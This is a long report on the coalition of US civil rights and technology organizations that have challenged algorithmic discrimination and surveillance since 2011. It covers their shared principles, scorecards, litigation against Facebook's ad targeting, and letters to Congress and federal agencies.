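# How the Leadership Conference, Upturn, the ACLU, Color of Change and EPIC work together on algorithmic harms

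## The organizations and how they began to work together

Employers, lenders, landlords, courts and police departments in the United States use automated systems to help decide whom to hire, lend to, house, detain or watch. These systems can treat people worse because of their race, sex, age or disability, sometimes by design and sometimes because the data behind them reflects past discrimination. Advocates use the term "algorithmic discrimination" for unjustified worse treatment or outcomes that an automated system causes for a legally protected group. Since 2011, a group of US civil rights and technology organizations has worked together against algorithmic discrimination and surveillance by automated systems. They publish shared principles, write to Congress and federal agencies, comment on proposed rules and testify. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights usually convenes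 them. More than 240 national organizations belong to this coalition, though several of the groups that work with it most closely on technology do not.

### What each organization contributes

The Leadership Conference began in 1950, when 30 organizations set out to lobby together for civil rights. It says in *Strength in Coalition* that the laws it helped to win include the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968. A sister body for research and education, the Leadership Conference Education Fund, followed in 1969. On technology, the two bodies mainly host meetings and send letters that other groups sign. Since September 2023 they have also run a joint hub for this work, the *Center for Civil Rights and Technology*.

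Upturn, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., supplies technical research. According to its *About* page, its staff investigate how people's opportunities are shaped by particular technologies, such as tenant screening services and automated decisions in public benefits programs like Medicaid.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brings legal cases. In September 2018 it filed a complaint against Facebook and ten advertisers with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The ACLU argued that Facebook's ad-targeting tools kept women and older men from seeing job ads. The Ford Foundation's *Lessons from the Table* recounts the case and adds that in March 2019 Facebook announced it would stop letting advertisers show ads only to people of a certain gender, race or age group. The account does not explain whether or how the complaint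 led to the announcement.

Color of Change, a racial justice group that began online, runs public campaigns. An early one drew attention to the money other civil rights organizations took from telecom companies, as SF Public Press' *Internet Access as the Next Civil Rights Battle?* reported in the fall of 2010.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) contributes knowledge of privacy law. The Leadership Conference's new center published a brief on AI and privacy, and its accompanying release, *People of Color Unprotected Against Data Driven Discrimination in US* (2024), quoted EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, as saying that state privacy laws need to ban data-driven discrimination.

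The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has helped draft two bills. Free Press (2019) announced the first, a model online privacy and civil rights act that its lobbying arm wrote with the Lawyers' Committee. The second, summarized in the Lawyers' Committee's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), deals with AI more broadly. Its drafters surveyed the main existing proposals for regulating AI and borrowed concepts from them. When the Lawyers' Committee released the bill, it said that the NAACP and the National Urban League, two of the oldest Black civil rights organizations, had endorsed it.

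### The split over net neutrality

In 2010, before they began drafting technology policy together, these organizations were fighting over net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider must treat all traffic alike, regardless of its sender or content. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was deciding how far to enforce it. Several long-established civil rights groups sided with the phone and cable companies or voiced doubts about regulation, while media justice groups, technology policy groups and newer racial justice groups wanted strong rules.

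Supporters of strong rules argued that providers would otherwise sell fast delivery to those who could pay and slow down or block the rest. In 2008, the FCC had found that Comcast secretly blocked its customers from using the file-sharing application BitTorrent. Supporters also worried about cost. Black and Latino users relied on mobile phones for internet access more than white users did, so an exemption for wireless service, which Google and Verizon proposed in August 2010, would have harmed them most. Color of Change's director, Rashad Robinson, later pointed to the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, where residents used social media to contest the first account of a police killing.

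On the other side, Gus West of the Hispanic Institute told SF Public Press that a ban on charging for priority would shrink the revenue companies could spend on extending their networks into underserved areas, and might raise prices for poor households. The leaders of several Asian American groups in this camp said they were still working out a position. Badger reported in 2011, in *Civil Rights Groups' Surprising Net-Neutrality Bedfellows*, that several NAACP branches had opposed net neutrality in comments to the FCC and that the national organization then had to clarify that it took no official stance.

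Donations from telecom companies made the argument bitter. Comcast told the FCC in 2010 that it and its foundation had given $1.8 billion in cash and in-kind support to minority community groups over nine years. The recipients included the NAACP, the National Urban League and the National Council of La Raza, the largest Latino advocacy group. Verizon gave the NAACP $500,000 in 2009. Sascha Meinrath, who headed the Open Technology Initiative at the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Badger that there was an "explicit quid pro quo" between donations and policy positions. The accusation persisted after that round of rulemaking. In late 2014 the Center for Public Integrity's *Urban League parrots telecom donors net neutrality stance* found that the Comcast Foundation had given the Urban League and its affiliates almost $2 million over two years, and that executives of Comcast,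 Verizon and AT&T sat on its board. Robinson wrote in HuffPost that the legacy groups were now helping corporations silence the people they had been founded to defend.

The accused groups denied that donors influenced their positions. The Urban League said so to the Center for Public Integrity, and Brent Wilkes of the League of United Latin American Citizens gave HuffPost much the same answer in 2014. David Honig's Minority Media and Telecommunications Council (MMTC) had filed comments against strict rules on behalf of more than 40 groups. He said the council took money from companies on both sides of the debate and opposed internet providers on other issues.

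The payments and board seats are well documented, but it is an inference that they changed anyone's position. William Winters, an organizer at Color of Change, argued in 2010 that they had, citing access and influence rather than hard evidence of a trade. The closest thing to such evidence came from two people on the other side. Joseph Torres of Free Press, a media reform group, said that a national organization, which he did not name, had privately told him it favored net neutrality but could not say so because of its telecom ties. Alex Nogales of the National Hispanic Media Coalition said that Verizon stopped giving to his group once it came out for strong rules. Yet his group kept its relationship with Comcast while opposing the company on the same issue. A company that funds its supporters and drops its critics will end up with friendly grantees even if its money changes no one's position.

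In October 2010 the Leadership Conference, the ACLU, the Urban League and others nonetheless wrote to the FCC about four goals they shared: broadband subsidies for poor households, honest billing, online privacy and access for people with disabilities. In the letter, published in the ACLU's *Civil Rights, Privacy And Consumer Organizations Call On The FCC* (2010), they asked the agency to secure its authority over these matters "regardless of how organizations view net neutrality". Much of the coalition's later work also left out whatever the signers could not agree on.

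### The Table

The Ford Foundation was funding organizations on both sides. According to its *Lessons from Ford's efforts to strengthen collaboration in civil rights*, the foundation asked itself how its grantees might learn each other's views and win something together instead of spending their energy fighting each other. Its answer, in 2011, was a standing forum now known as the Civil Rights, Technology, and Privacy Table (the Table).

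Ten organizations founded it. Four were civil rights groups: the Leadership Conference Education Fund, the NAACP, the National Urban League and the National Council of La Raza (now UnidosUS). The other six worked on media justice or public interest technology: the Center for Media Justice, the Media and Democracy Coalition, Public Knowledge, Free Press, New America's Open Technology Institute and Consumer Reports. Ford asked the Education Fund to host and facilitate monthly meetings in Washington, partly because it had a record of running coalitions and partly because all the older civil rights groups taking part already belonged to the Leadership Conference.

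The early work was deliberately modest. Ford commissioned a polling firm to test messages on two uncontroversial subjects, surprise charges on phone bills and the price of calls from prison. Members helped shape the poll, then traveled together to Atlanta, Chicago and New York to watch the focus groups. In 2012 they went on a retreat in rural Maine, with free time scheduled for one-on-one conversations. Retreats became a regular event.

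Hired consultants did much of the work that the members lacked the time or skill to do. The consultants wrote reports on police body cameras, payday loans, facial recognition and predictive policing, ran opinion research, and helped draft position statements and comments to agencies. Starting in 2014, the facilitator also brought in guest speakers. That year the members produced their best-known text, a set of civil rights principles for big data.

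As membership grew past 30, members began doing the substantive work in working groups. A member would suggest a topic, volunteer to lead a group on it and invite others, including outside experts. By 2018 and 2019 there were 13 groups, on subjects including pretrial algorithms, facial recognition, commercial data practices, surveillance of immigrants and the technology of the 2020 census. Ford's list of members who joined after 2011 includes the ACLU Foundation, the Color Of Change Education Fund, the Lawyers' Committee and Upturn. EPIC is not on the list, but it has signed documents alongside many of the organizations that are.

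Ford wanted a table rather than a coalition because a coalition is under pressure to speak with one voice. People at a table have to work together but need not agree on everything, and Ford calls this freedom a "release valve" for tensions that might otherwise wreck the relationship. A dispute over net neutrality tested the idea. In February 2017, as The Intercept's *Civil Rights Groups, Funded by Telecoms, Back Donald Trump's Plan* (2017) reported, the NAACP and the Urban League signed an MMTC letter asking for Congress to write the rules, which was what the industry wanted. Free Press and the Center for Media Justice publicly attacked the letter. All four groups were founding members of the Table. They had not settled their original quarrel after six years of meetings, but they were still meeting.

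In 2017 Ford commissioned an evaluation of the first six years. It found real strains:

- Once the working groups took over the detailed discussion, the monthly meetings felt less productive, and some members feared that the Table was spreading itself too thin.
- Turnover made it hard for a time to keep the membership racially diverse, or to balance legal and policy groups against those representing affected communities.
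- Some grassroots organizations chafed at the emphasis on legal detail and policy analysis.
- Taking part cost staff time and travel money, which weighed most on small groups and on those far from Washington.

Ford also concluded that the model suits principles, scorecards, reports and sign-on letters, but that it is probably unrealistic to expect the whole Table to run a campaign to change policy.

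The evidence for what the Table achieved is thinner. Ford credits it with helping to extend Lifeline, the federal phone subsidy for poor households, to broadband, and with helping to persuade the FCC to cap the price of prison calls in 2015. A federal appeals court struck down the caps in June 2017. Ford cites no evidence that the Table influenced either decision, such as an official acknowledging it. Ford had founded and funded the Table, every founding member was a Ford grantee, and Ford published the lessons itself without naming the evaluator. The findings about strains deserve more trust than the list of wins, because a funder has little reason to invent strains.

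Two studies from outside Ford are relevant to its premise that relationships come first. Bernholz, Ozer and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Advocacy*, drew on interviews in the US, Canada, the UK and the EU and an online survey in the US. They found that 17 of 21 digital policy organizations had joined a campaign or coalition with groups from the other field, compared with 18 of 39 other civil society organizations. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but it suggests the gap Ford saw in 2010 had not closed a decade later. Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, studied health policy lobbying and found that groups with closer ties to a coalition's other members tended to put more work into it, though this result depended on how they specified their statistical model.

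### Who may speak for whom

The Table's statements do not automatically commit its members. A working group drafts a text, often with a consultant's help. Members and invited outsiders criticize the draft, and organizations then decide whether to endorse it.

When it speaks as a coalition, the Leadership Conference works through 11 task forces of member organizations, each covering a field such as employment, housing and lending, or voting rights. According to The Leadership Conference's *Task Forces*, co-chairs from the member groups coordinate strategy and messaging, and the task forces list their priorities at the start of each Congress. The media and telecommunications task force handles communications and technology policy. The ACLU was its co-chair when it joined the comments in ACLU's *Leadership Conference Media/Telecommunications Task Force Comments on Solutions 2020 Call to Action*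 (2017). The co-chairs listed more recently come from the United Church of Christ's communications office, UnidosUS and the Lawyers' Committee, while the ACLU chairs the justice reform task force.

The Leadership Conference's *Protect Lifeline and Diverse Media Ownership* (2017), a November letter to the FCC's chairman, is an example of what this process produces. The letter is written on behalf of the whole coalition, but only the president, Vanita Gupta, signed it. The task force's co-chairs, from the United Church of Christ and the ACLU, are listed at the end as contacts for questions.

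Members can still dissent from the coalition's positions. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops quit in May 2010 over the coalition's positions on who should serve as judges. In *Statement by Wade Henderson on the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops' Membership*, Henderson (2010) replied for the Leadership Conference that members need not accept every majority position and that each keeps its "complete sovereignty". A letter from the president is therefore good evidence of the coalition's position but weak evidence of any one member's.

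Joint letters are the loosest form of cooperation. One or a few organizations draft the text and others sign it, which commits them only to that text. Organizations outside the coalition can also sign, which matters here because The Leadership Conference's *The Coalition* lists the ACLU and the Lawyers' Committee as members but not Color of Change, EPIC or Upturn. EPIC's *Over 40 Civil Rights, Civil Liberties, and Consumer Groups Call on Congress* (2019) describes a February 2019 letter to Congress that EPIC signed with 43 other groups. Color of Change signed the letter in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Civil Rights, Civil Liberties and Consumer Groups Urge Congress*. Far more groups signed The Leadership Conference's *Letter to House and Senate Leadership on Federal Policing Priorities* (2020), which was sent on behalf of the coalition "and the 451 undersigned organizations".

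A long list of coalition members shows little about who did the work. Heaney and Leifeld write that organizations join a coalition by lending it their names, and some subset of them must then attend the meetings, draft the letters and lobby the officials. They cite research by Kevin Hula and Marie Hojnacki, which found that some groups lead while others take specialized or peripheral roles. The list can also be unreliable. The ACLU's release about the October 2010 broadband letter includes the NAACP among the senders, but the signatures printed below the letter do not.

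In late 2025 the Leadership Conference announced a stronger commitment, a mutual support agreement, in *Civil Rights Organizations Launch Coalition Unity Pact in Response to Government Attacks*. Signers promise to stand by one another if the federal government targets any of them.

### Foundation money and Upturn's changing purpose

Foundations pay for much of this work. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Civil Rights, Technology, and Privacy Table* records $400,000 to the Education Fund for May 2019 to April 2021. Ford renewed the grant at the same amount for the next two years, and a third $400,000 grant ran to April 2025. The MacArthur Foundation supports the Table's host, the Education Fund, more broadly. MacArthur Foundation's *The Leadership Conference Education Fund* lists a three-year grant of $600,000 in 2023 for its media and technology program and $1 million in 2025 for general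 operations.

The MacArthur Foundation also supported Upturn's change from a consulting firm to a nonprofit. David Robinson and Harlan Yu had founded the firm in 2011 to advise nonprofits and foundations on technology policy. In 2017, the year it became a nonprofit, MacArthur gave it a three-year grant of $750,000 for general operations. The grant description lists the work MacArthur expected, including research reports and "multi-organization outputs such as statements of principles". The shared texts of the following years therefore owed something to foundation planning as well as to agreement among advocates.

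Upturn has since stated its purpose more sharply. In 2017 MacArthur described it as promoting equity and justice in how people design, govern and use digital technology. Upturn still uses a version of that line, but it now says its purpose is to challenge "the material harms of AI, algorithms, and data on people's lives". It accuses corporations of using AI to exploit workers and concentrate wealth, and governments of using it to enforce austerity. These concerns go well beyond discrimination against protected groups. In April 2026 Upturn (2026) named Tina M. Park, a sociologist who had led research on inclusive design at the Partnership on AI, to succeed Yu as executive director from May 11.

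## 2014 to 2020: shared principles on data, policing, bail and hiring

### The 2014 principles and the White House review

Members of the Table released the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data* on February 27, 2014. "Big data" was then the usual name for collecting personal information on a huge scale and analyzing it by computer. The White House was partway through a 90-day review of the subject, and the groups wanted to influence it before it ended. They said in The Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014) that national civil rights organizations had never before spoken publicly about what privacy and big data meant for communities of color, women and other disadvantaged groups.

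Fourteen organizations signed. The Leadership Conference, the ACLU and Color of Change were among them, and so were groups from both sides of the net neutrality fight, including Free Press and the National Urban League. Upturn did not sign, but Rieke, Robinson and Yu, in *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*, wrote that the firm had served as the coalition's technical adviser. The signers set five aims:

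- Stop high-tech profiling, by putting clear limits on surveillance tools and auditing their use.
- Ensure fairness in automated decisions, by judging systems on their effects on real people, with independent review where necessary.
- Preserve constitutional principles, such as search warrants and independent oversight of the police.
- Give people more control over how companies collect, use and share their personal information, and require judicial process before the government obtains any that is not public.
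- Protect people from inaccurate data, by letting them see and correct the records behind important decisions about them.

With the second aim, the groups warned that a system can easily reinforce existing disparities if it takes no account of them. On this view, removing race from the data does not make a system fair. The warning came up repeatedly in later disputes.

ColorOfChange complained in *Civil Rights Coalition Releases Core Principles on Civil Rights and Privacy Online* that the Obama administration had sought input from the technology industry and civil liberties groups but not from civil rights advocates. Officials had heard from those advocates by the time the White House finished its review of big data and privacy on May 1. The White House's *Big Data and Privacy Working Group Review* (2014) lists civil rights groups among the participants, and PBS reported that discrimination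 emerged as "an unexpected concern" in the officials' meetings. Civil rights leaders had told them, for example, about employers who map where job applicants live and use that to rate them.

The final report, the White House's *Big Data* (2014), cites the principles in a footnote to a sentence about the civil rights community's fear of digital "redlining". The term comes from banks drawing boundaries around neighborhoods where they would not lend. The White House also called big data's potential to enable new forms of discrimination a significant finding. EPIC's *White House Publishes Report on "Big Data and Future of Privacy"* (2014) lists six recommendations, including one to expand technical expertise to stop discrimination. The footnote officially acknowledges the groups' concern, and the press account places civil rights leaders in the meetings. This is more than most of the coalition's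 documents show, but neither source establishes that the recommendation came from the groups.

### What the groups changed in 2020

On October 21, 2020, 26 organizations released a revised set of six principles, reprinted in Open MIC's *Civil Rights Leaders Announce Principles to Protect Civil Rights and Technology* (2020). This time Upturn and the Lawyers' Committee signed, but the National Urban League did not.

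Two of the principles were new. One was that technology should actively help people who have historically faced discrimination, for instance through better internet access, and that designers should consult the communities most affected. The other was transparency and accountability, including a fair appeals process for any technology that significantly affects people's lives. The separate principle on inaccurate data disappeared, along with the explicit right to correct one's records. On privacy, the emphasis moved from individual control toward baseline legal limits on what data companies may collect and how they may use it.

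The larger change was that the groups came to oppose some uses of these tools altogether. In 2014 they had mostly asked for limits, audits and review, assuming that companies and police would keep using the tools. In 2020 they wrote that some surveillance technologies should never be deployed, and that in many high-stakes decisions the best outcome is "to not use automated tools". Their work on particular technologies had moved the same way, from seeking rules for police cameras in 2015 to urging courts by 2018 to stop using risk scores.

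### Body-worn cameras

More police departments bought body cameras after the unrest in Ferguson and Baltimore. Civil rights groups hoped the footage would expose misconduct but feared it would also add to the surveillance of communities of color. The Justice Department requested material for an online toolkit it was assembling for police, and The Leadership Conference (2015) replied on March 31. On May 15, 34 organizations released shared principles on the cameras. Wade Henderson argued for them before a Senate subcommittee four days later (*Testimony on Body-Worn Cameras by Wade Henderson*, 2015).

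Upturn's *Civil Rights Principles on Body Worn Cameras* (2015) says that Upturn coordinated the drafting of the principles, and New America's *OTI Joins Broad Coalition of Civil Rights and Privacy Advocates* credits the Leadership Conference with leading the effort. The signers asked police departments to write camera policies in public, commit to narrow purposes, and set clear rules for recording, storage and access. They also wanted departments to release footage where it would promote accountability and to keep officers' written reports independent of the footage.

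The Leadership Conference and Upturn then checked whether departments were doing any of this. Their first scorecard, *Police Body Worn Cameras* (2015), covered 25 departments, and the Justice Department put a copy on its website. By November 2017 the scorecard covered 75 departments. Route Fifty's *Updated Body Camera Policy Scorecard Shows Very Little Progress Being Made* (2017) lists the eight criteria. They are whether a department publishes its policy, limits officers' discretion over when to record, protects personal privacy, stops officers from watching footage before they file a report, limits how long it keeps footage, guards against tampering and misuse, shows footage to people who file complaints, and limits facial recognition.

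Few departments did well on the criteria for which The Leadership Conference's *Updated Scorecard and New Report Examine Local Police Body Camera Programs* gives totals:

| Safeguard in the department's policy | Departments, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| People filing misconduct complaints may view all relevant footage | 4 |
| Any limit on using facial recognition with the cameras | 7 |
| Deletion of unneeded footage within six months | 11 |
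| Some restriction on officers watching footage before reporting | 13 |
| Officers must always write a report before watching | 0 |

The last two rows concern what the organizations call clean reporting. An officer writes a report from memory, then watches the footage and files a supplement. If the officer watches first, the report is no longer independent evidence, because the footage may have shaped the officer's memory.

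The scorecard seems to have had little effect in its early years. Of the 51 departments that the organizations scored in both August 2016 and 2017, 26 kept the same scores, 18 improved slightly and seven got worse, including Chicago and Houston. Baltimore improved on four of the eight criteria, but neither Route Fifty nor the organizations attributed that to the scorecard. The 2017 edition is the latest comparable count, so it is unclear how many departments meet the criteria today.

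### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. In August 2016 Upturn published a study of it, *Stuck in a Pattern*, and summarized the results in *Predictive policing is happening now*. The study found that at least 20 of the country's 50 largest police departments had used the software and at least 11 more were considering it. Chicago was the only place where Upturn could find any policy governing the software's use.

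Upturn's main objection was to the data. Police records show the offenses that police detect, which depends partly on where officers patrol. Software that learns from those records sends officers back to the same neighborhoods, where they make more arrests and issue more citations, which are then added to the records. There was also no good evidence that the tools made anyone safer. Upturn knew of two rigorous US evaluations by independent researchers, both from the RAND Corporation. RAND found no safety benefit from an early version of Chicago's list of people at risk of involvement in violence, or from a program built by the Shreveport police. Several studies by developers of such tools did find a benefit.

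On the day the study appeared, 17 organizations, including the Leadership Conference, the ACLU and Color of Change, released *Predictive Policing Today* (2016), a statement Upturn helped draft. They demanded public debate and independent assessment before any department adopted a system at scale, and regular audits with results broken down by race and neighborhood. They did not ask for a general ban, but they argued that a computer's forecast can never justify a stop, search or arrest. They also saw better uses for the data, such as directing social services to people who need them or spotting officers who might commit misconduct.

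PredPol, a leading vendor, replied to such criticism that its algorithm used no data on race, which it said eliminated "the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" (The Markup, 2021). That does not answer the objection, because the locations of past crimes can reflect past policing even if nobody records race. The critics' evidence also had gaps. The Markup noted that vendors had not released their raw data, so there were few independent reviews, and that an influential 2016 study of PredPol had not examined actual predictions. The two RAND evaluations covered other tools.

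Some of the best-known programs have since ended. Chicago had abandoned its list by early 2020, and Los Angeles dropped PredPol that April. Los Angeles cited its budget, and its decision came nearly four years after the statement, so the timing is weak evidence that the statement had any influence. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, though other vendors still sell forecasting software.

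### Pretrial risk assessment

Courts that want to rely less on money bail, which keeps people in jail because they cannot pay, often turn to pretrial risk assessment tools. These tools use records of past cases to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime before trial. One of the most common, the Public Safety Assessment, came from the foundation of Laura and John Arnold. According to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, the tool's developers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions to choose and score the factors that predict each outcome.

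In July 2018 more than 100 organizations signed a statement against using pretrial risk assessment tools as a substitute for money bail. They wanted jurisdictions to end money bail, make fewer arrests and detain people only as a last resort, after a prompt individual hearing with a defense. Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018) lists their conditions for places that kept the tools. Developers should design the tools with community input, to reduce racial disparities and to predict success in returning to court. Independent experts should validate the tools regularly, and defendants should be able to challenge them.

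The signers' two main arguments appear in The Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. The first was that biased policing produces biased records, which make Black and Latino defendants look riskier than white ones. David Robinson of Upturn made the second by asking, "risk of what?" Missing a court date is not the same as fleeing, and a failed drug test is weak evidence of whether someone will hurt another person.

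The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund reported that New York City's tool had rated 88% of the fund's clients as moderate or high risk and had not recommended them for release, yet 95% of its clients made all their court dates. This suggests that the city's threshold was too cautious. But the clients may not be typical of defendants, and the fund's director credited phone reminders with helping people appear.

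The Arnold Foundation answered that a score does not replace a judge, who can ignore it, and that early research showed such tools could reduce detention and racial disparities. The ACLU's Jeffery Robinson accepted that New Jersey, which used the Arnold tool, had improved its release rates, but he objected that a score lacks the individual information a judge needs.

Researchers also disagreed. In July 2019, 27 of them signed a statement, announced by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), that no existing tool could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. Others argued in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that the tools can benefit both people of color and white people, provided courts use the results. The two groups were partly answering different questions, since a tool can predict violence poorly and still lead to more releases than a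 judge with a bail schedule.

Some former supporters of pretrial risk assessment tools changed their minds. Five associations of public defenders and defense lawyers had endorsed the tools in May 2017. Their *Joint Statement* (2019) cited "thoughtful concerns" about racial disparities and left the choice to defense lawyers and affected communities in each jurisdiction. The Pretrial Justice Institute had promoted the tools for years, and New Jersey adopted one partly at its urging, according to Simonite's *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* (2020). The institute withdrew its support in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) and wrote that it had been wrong.

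The institute acknowledged that "about three years ago" it had heard, but not fully appreciated, opposition from civil rights organizations, affected people and researchers. That was about early 2017, well before the 2018 joint statement. The admission is therefore strong evidence that civil rights groups helped change the institute's mind, but weaker evidence that the joint statement did.

The reversal partly affected policy in at least one state. According to Supreme Court of Ohio materials, concerns about bias, which had also influenced the institute, prevented support for a statewide requirement. Ohio judges may still adopt a tool locally. California kept its tools and has studied them. California Courts' *Pretrial Release* lists validation reports on four of them and a separate report on reducing bias. Overall, the tools have outlasted the campaign against them. According to *2026 Criminal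 Justice and Civil Liberties* (2026), a presentation to Hawaii's legislature, 23 other states have bail laws that involve pretrial risk assessment, as Hawaii's do, and only three states have eliminated cash bail.

### Discriminatory advertising on Facebook

The groups' division of work is clearest in the fight over Facebook's advertising. In October 2016 ProPublica revealed that advertisers could hide ads from users whom Facebook had assigned to Black, Hispanic or other "ethnic affinities". Four members of the Congressional Black Caucus wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Congressional Black Caucus Challenges Facebook Ethnic Affinities* (2016). On November 3 users sued Facebook in a proposed class action, which the company called "utterly without merit", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2016).

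Eight days later Facebook said it would stop advertisers from using these categories for housing, job and credit ads. In *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (2016), the company thanked the Leadership Conference, the ACLU, Upturn and four other organizations for a "constructive dialogue". The Ford Foundation counts this issue among the Table's successes, and Facebook's official acknowledgement supports that. But the press, members of Congress and a lawsuit also put pressure on the company. The promise did not solve the problem, and in November 2017 Facebook had to suspend advertisers' ability to exclude racial groups, as Fortune's *Facebook Suspends Ad Targeting That Allows for Discrimination* (2017) reported.

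The ACLU brought its 2018 complaint about sex and age discrimination with the law firm Outten & Golden and the Communications Workers of America, a union. They acted on behalf of three women, the union's female members and a proposed class of millions. According to Outten & Golden's *Employers are using Facebook to target job ads*, they gathered the evidence by having Facebook users search for work online and watching which job ads appeared in their feeds. Ads from the ten employers reached men but not women. When the men clicked on Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" feature, they could see how the advertiser had chosen its audience.

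While the case was pending, campaigners kept up public pressure. In a joint letter that November, The Leadership Conference and Color Of Change (2018) told Zuckerberg and the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, that Facebook had undermined democracy and civil society. Color of Change later helped organize the Stop Hate for Profit advertising boycott of July 2020, though the boycott mainly targeted hate speech.

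The limits Facebook announced in March 2019 were part of a settlement, which ACLU's *Facebook EEOC Complaints* dates to March 19. They applied to housing, job and credit ads, and also barred targeting by ZIP code. The settlement also resolved a suit by the National Fair Housing Alliance. Sandberg publicly attributed the changes to the settlements and to continuing advice from civil rights experts. That July, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found reasonable cause to believe that several of the employers had broken federal law.

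The settlement dealt with the audience an advertiser selects. Facebook's software then decides which people in that audience see the ad. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, including Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke of Upturn, tested this second step in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They bought ads for different jobs, aimed them at the same audience and recorded who saw them. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences in which Black and white voters lived in different regions, then inferred viewers' race from their region.

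In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. The researchers had not requested these differences, so limits on advertisers' choices could not have prevented them.

Ford's credit to the Table therefore applies only to the 2016 promise. The binding 2019 change came from litigation brought by the ACLU and others, not by the Table. Skewed ad delivery took longer to address. In June 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a Justice Department housing discrimination suit and agreed to build a system that narrows the gap between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who see it. Meta later extended the system to job and credit ads.

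### Hiring assessments

Many employers use software to screen or score job applicants through online tests, games or recorded interviews. In July 2020 the Leadership Conference, Upturn and allied groups published *Civil Rights Principles for Hiring Assessment Technologies*. The five principles are nondiscrimination, job-relatedness, notice and explanation, auditing, and oversight and accountability. Job-relatedness matters because software can find traits that are common among a company's current staff but unrelated to doing the job well. If past hiring was biased, screening for those traits can repeat the bias.

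Employers still use these tools widely. New York City has adopted parts of two of the demands. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and notify candidates. The law does not require a tool to measure anything relevant to the job, and employers may keep using a tool that does badly in its audit, subject to other discrimination laws.

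## 2019 to 2024: letters to Congress, the White House and federal agencies

In February 2019, as Congress considered a national privacy law, more than 40 organizations wrote that any such law must also protect civil rights. The Leadership Conference, the ACLU, Color of Change, EPIC, the Lawyers' Committee and Upturn signed, and they took their demands from the 2014 principles. They argued that laws against discrimination had applied to offline businesses for decades and should apply online too.

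In a release about the letter, EPIC and the other signers cited abuses including discriminatory housing and job ads and attempts to deceive voters. They wanted Congress to stop companies from using personal data to discriminate, and to make them disclose how they use it in automated decisions. Companies would also have to guard against disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group and can be unlawful even without proof of intent. Both individuals and the government would be able to enforce the law.

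Congress passed no such law. After Joe Biden became president in January 2021, the groups also took their requests to the executive branch.

### The July 2021 letter and memos

On July 13, 2021, 27 organizations wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. *Proposals for the Biden Administration to Address Technology's Role in Discrimination*, by Yu, Rieke and Duarte, reproduces the letter. The signers complained that the Trump administration's guidance on AI, which favored growth over safeguards, was still in force. They also objected that a new federal task force on AI research had no member whose work focused on algorithmic bias or civil rights. In general terms, they asked the office to help agencies find out how technology worsens racial inequity, give civil rights groups seats on advisory bodies, and fund research on preventing discrimination.

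The detailed recommendations were in three attached memos to federal agencies, on hiring, housing and finance. Only seven or eight groups signed each memo, and according to a note to the main letter, not all 27 signers endorsed every recommendation. The Leadership Conference signed the hiring memo but not the other two.

In the hiring memo, the ACLU's *Addressing Technology's Role in Hiring Discrimination* (2021), the signers urged the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to open investigations into new hiring tools on its own initiative. Job applicants seldom complain because they rarely know that software has rejected them, let alone why. As of January 2021, the EEOC had not acted on a single complaint about these tools.

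In the ACLU's *Addressing Technology's Role in Housing Discrimination* (2021), the groups focused on the records that tenant screening companies sell to landlords. Many landlords turn away anyone with an eviction filing, though few of the about three million cases landlords file each year end in a judgment for the landlord at trial. The groups wanted the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to say that such screening is lawful only if it is necessary and narrowly tailored.

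The finance memo, ACLU's *Addressing Technology’s Role in Financial Services Discrimination* (2021), rests on a technical point. A lender can often build several models that predict repayment about equally well, and some of them will reject fewer people from protected groups. The signers wanted regulators to push lenders to look for those models and use them. The agencies' responses to five of the memos' requests were mixed:

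| Request in July 2021 | Response by the end of 2024 | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HUD should limit the use of eviction and credit records in tenant screening | HUD issued guidance in May 2024 | HUD withdrew it in September |
| HUD should say that ad platforms can be liable for how their software delivers housing ads | HUD issued guidance in May 2024 | HUD withdrew it in September |
| The EEOC should publish informal guidance on hiring software | The EEOC published documents on disability law in 2022 and on race and sex discrimination in 2023 | The EEOC took them off its website in January |
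| Agencies should update their 1978 guidelines on employee selection | No update | Not applicable |
| The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau should again make payday lenders check that borrowers can repay | The bureau did not restore the rule | Not applicable |

HUD's guidance is close to what the groups requested. According to National Consumer Law Center's *HUD Takes Aim at Discriminatory Practices by Tenant Screening Companies*, the department warned landlords about relying on credit history, eviction history and criminal records, and Upturn's Natasha Duarte welcomed the result. But HUD attributed the guidance to a presidential order on AI and also cited its commitment in a White House plan for renters' rights, without mentioning the memo. The similarity is good evidence that the groups and HUD wanted the same thing, but weaker evidence that the groups caused the guidance.

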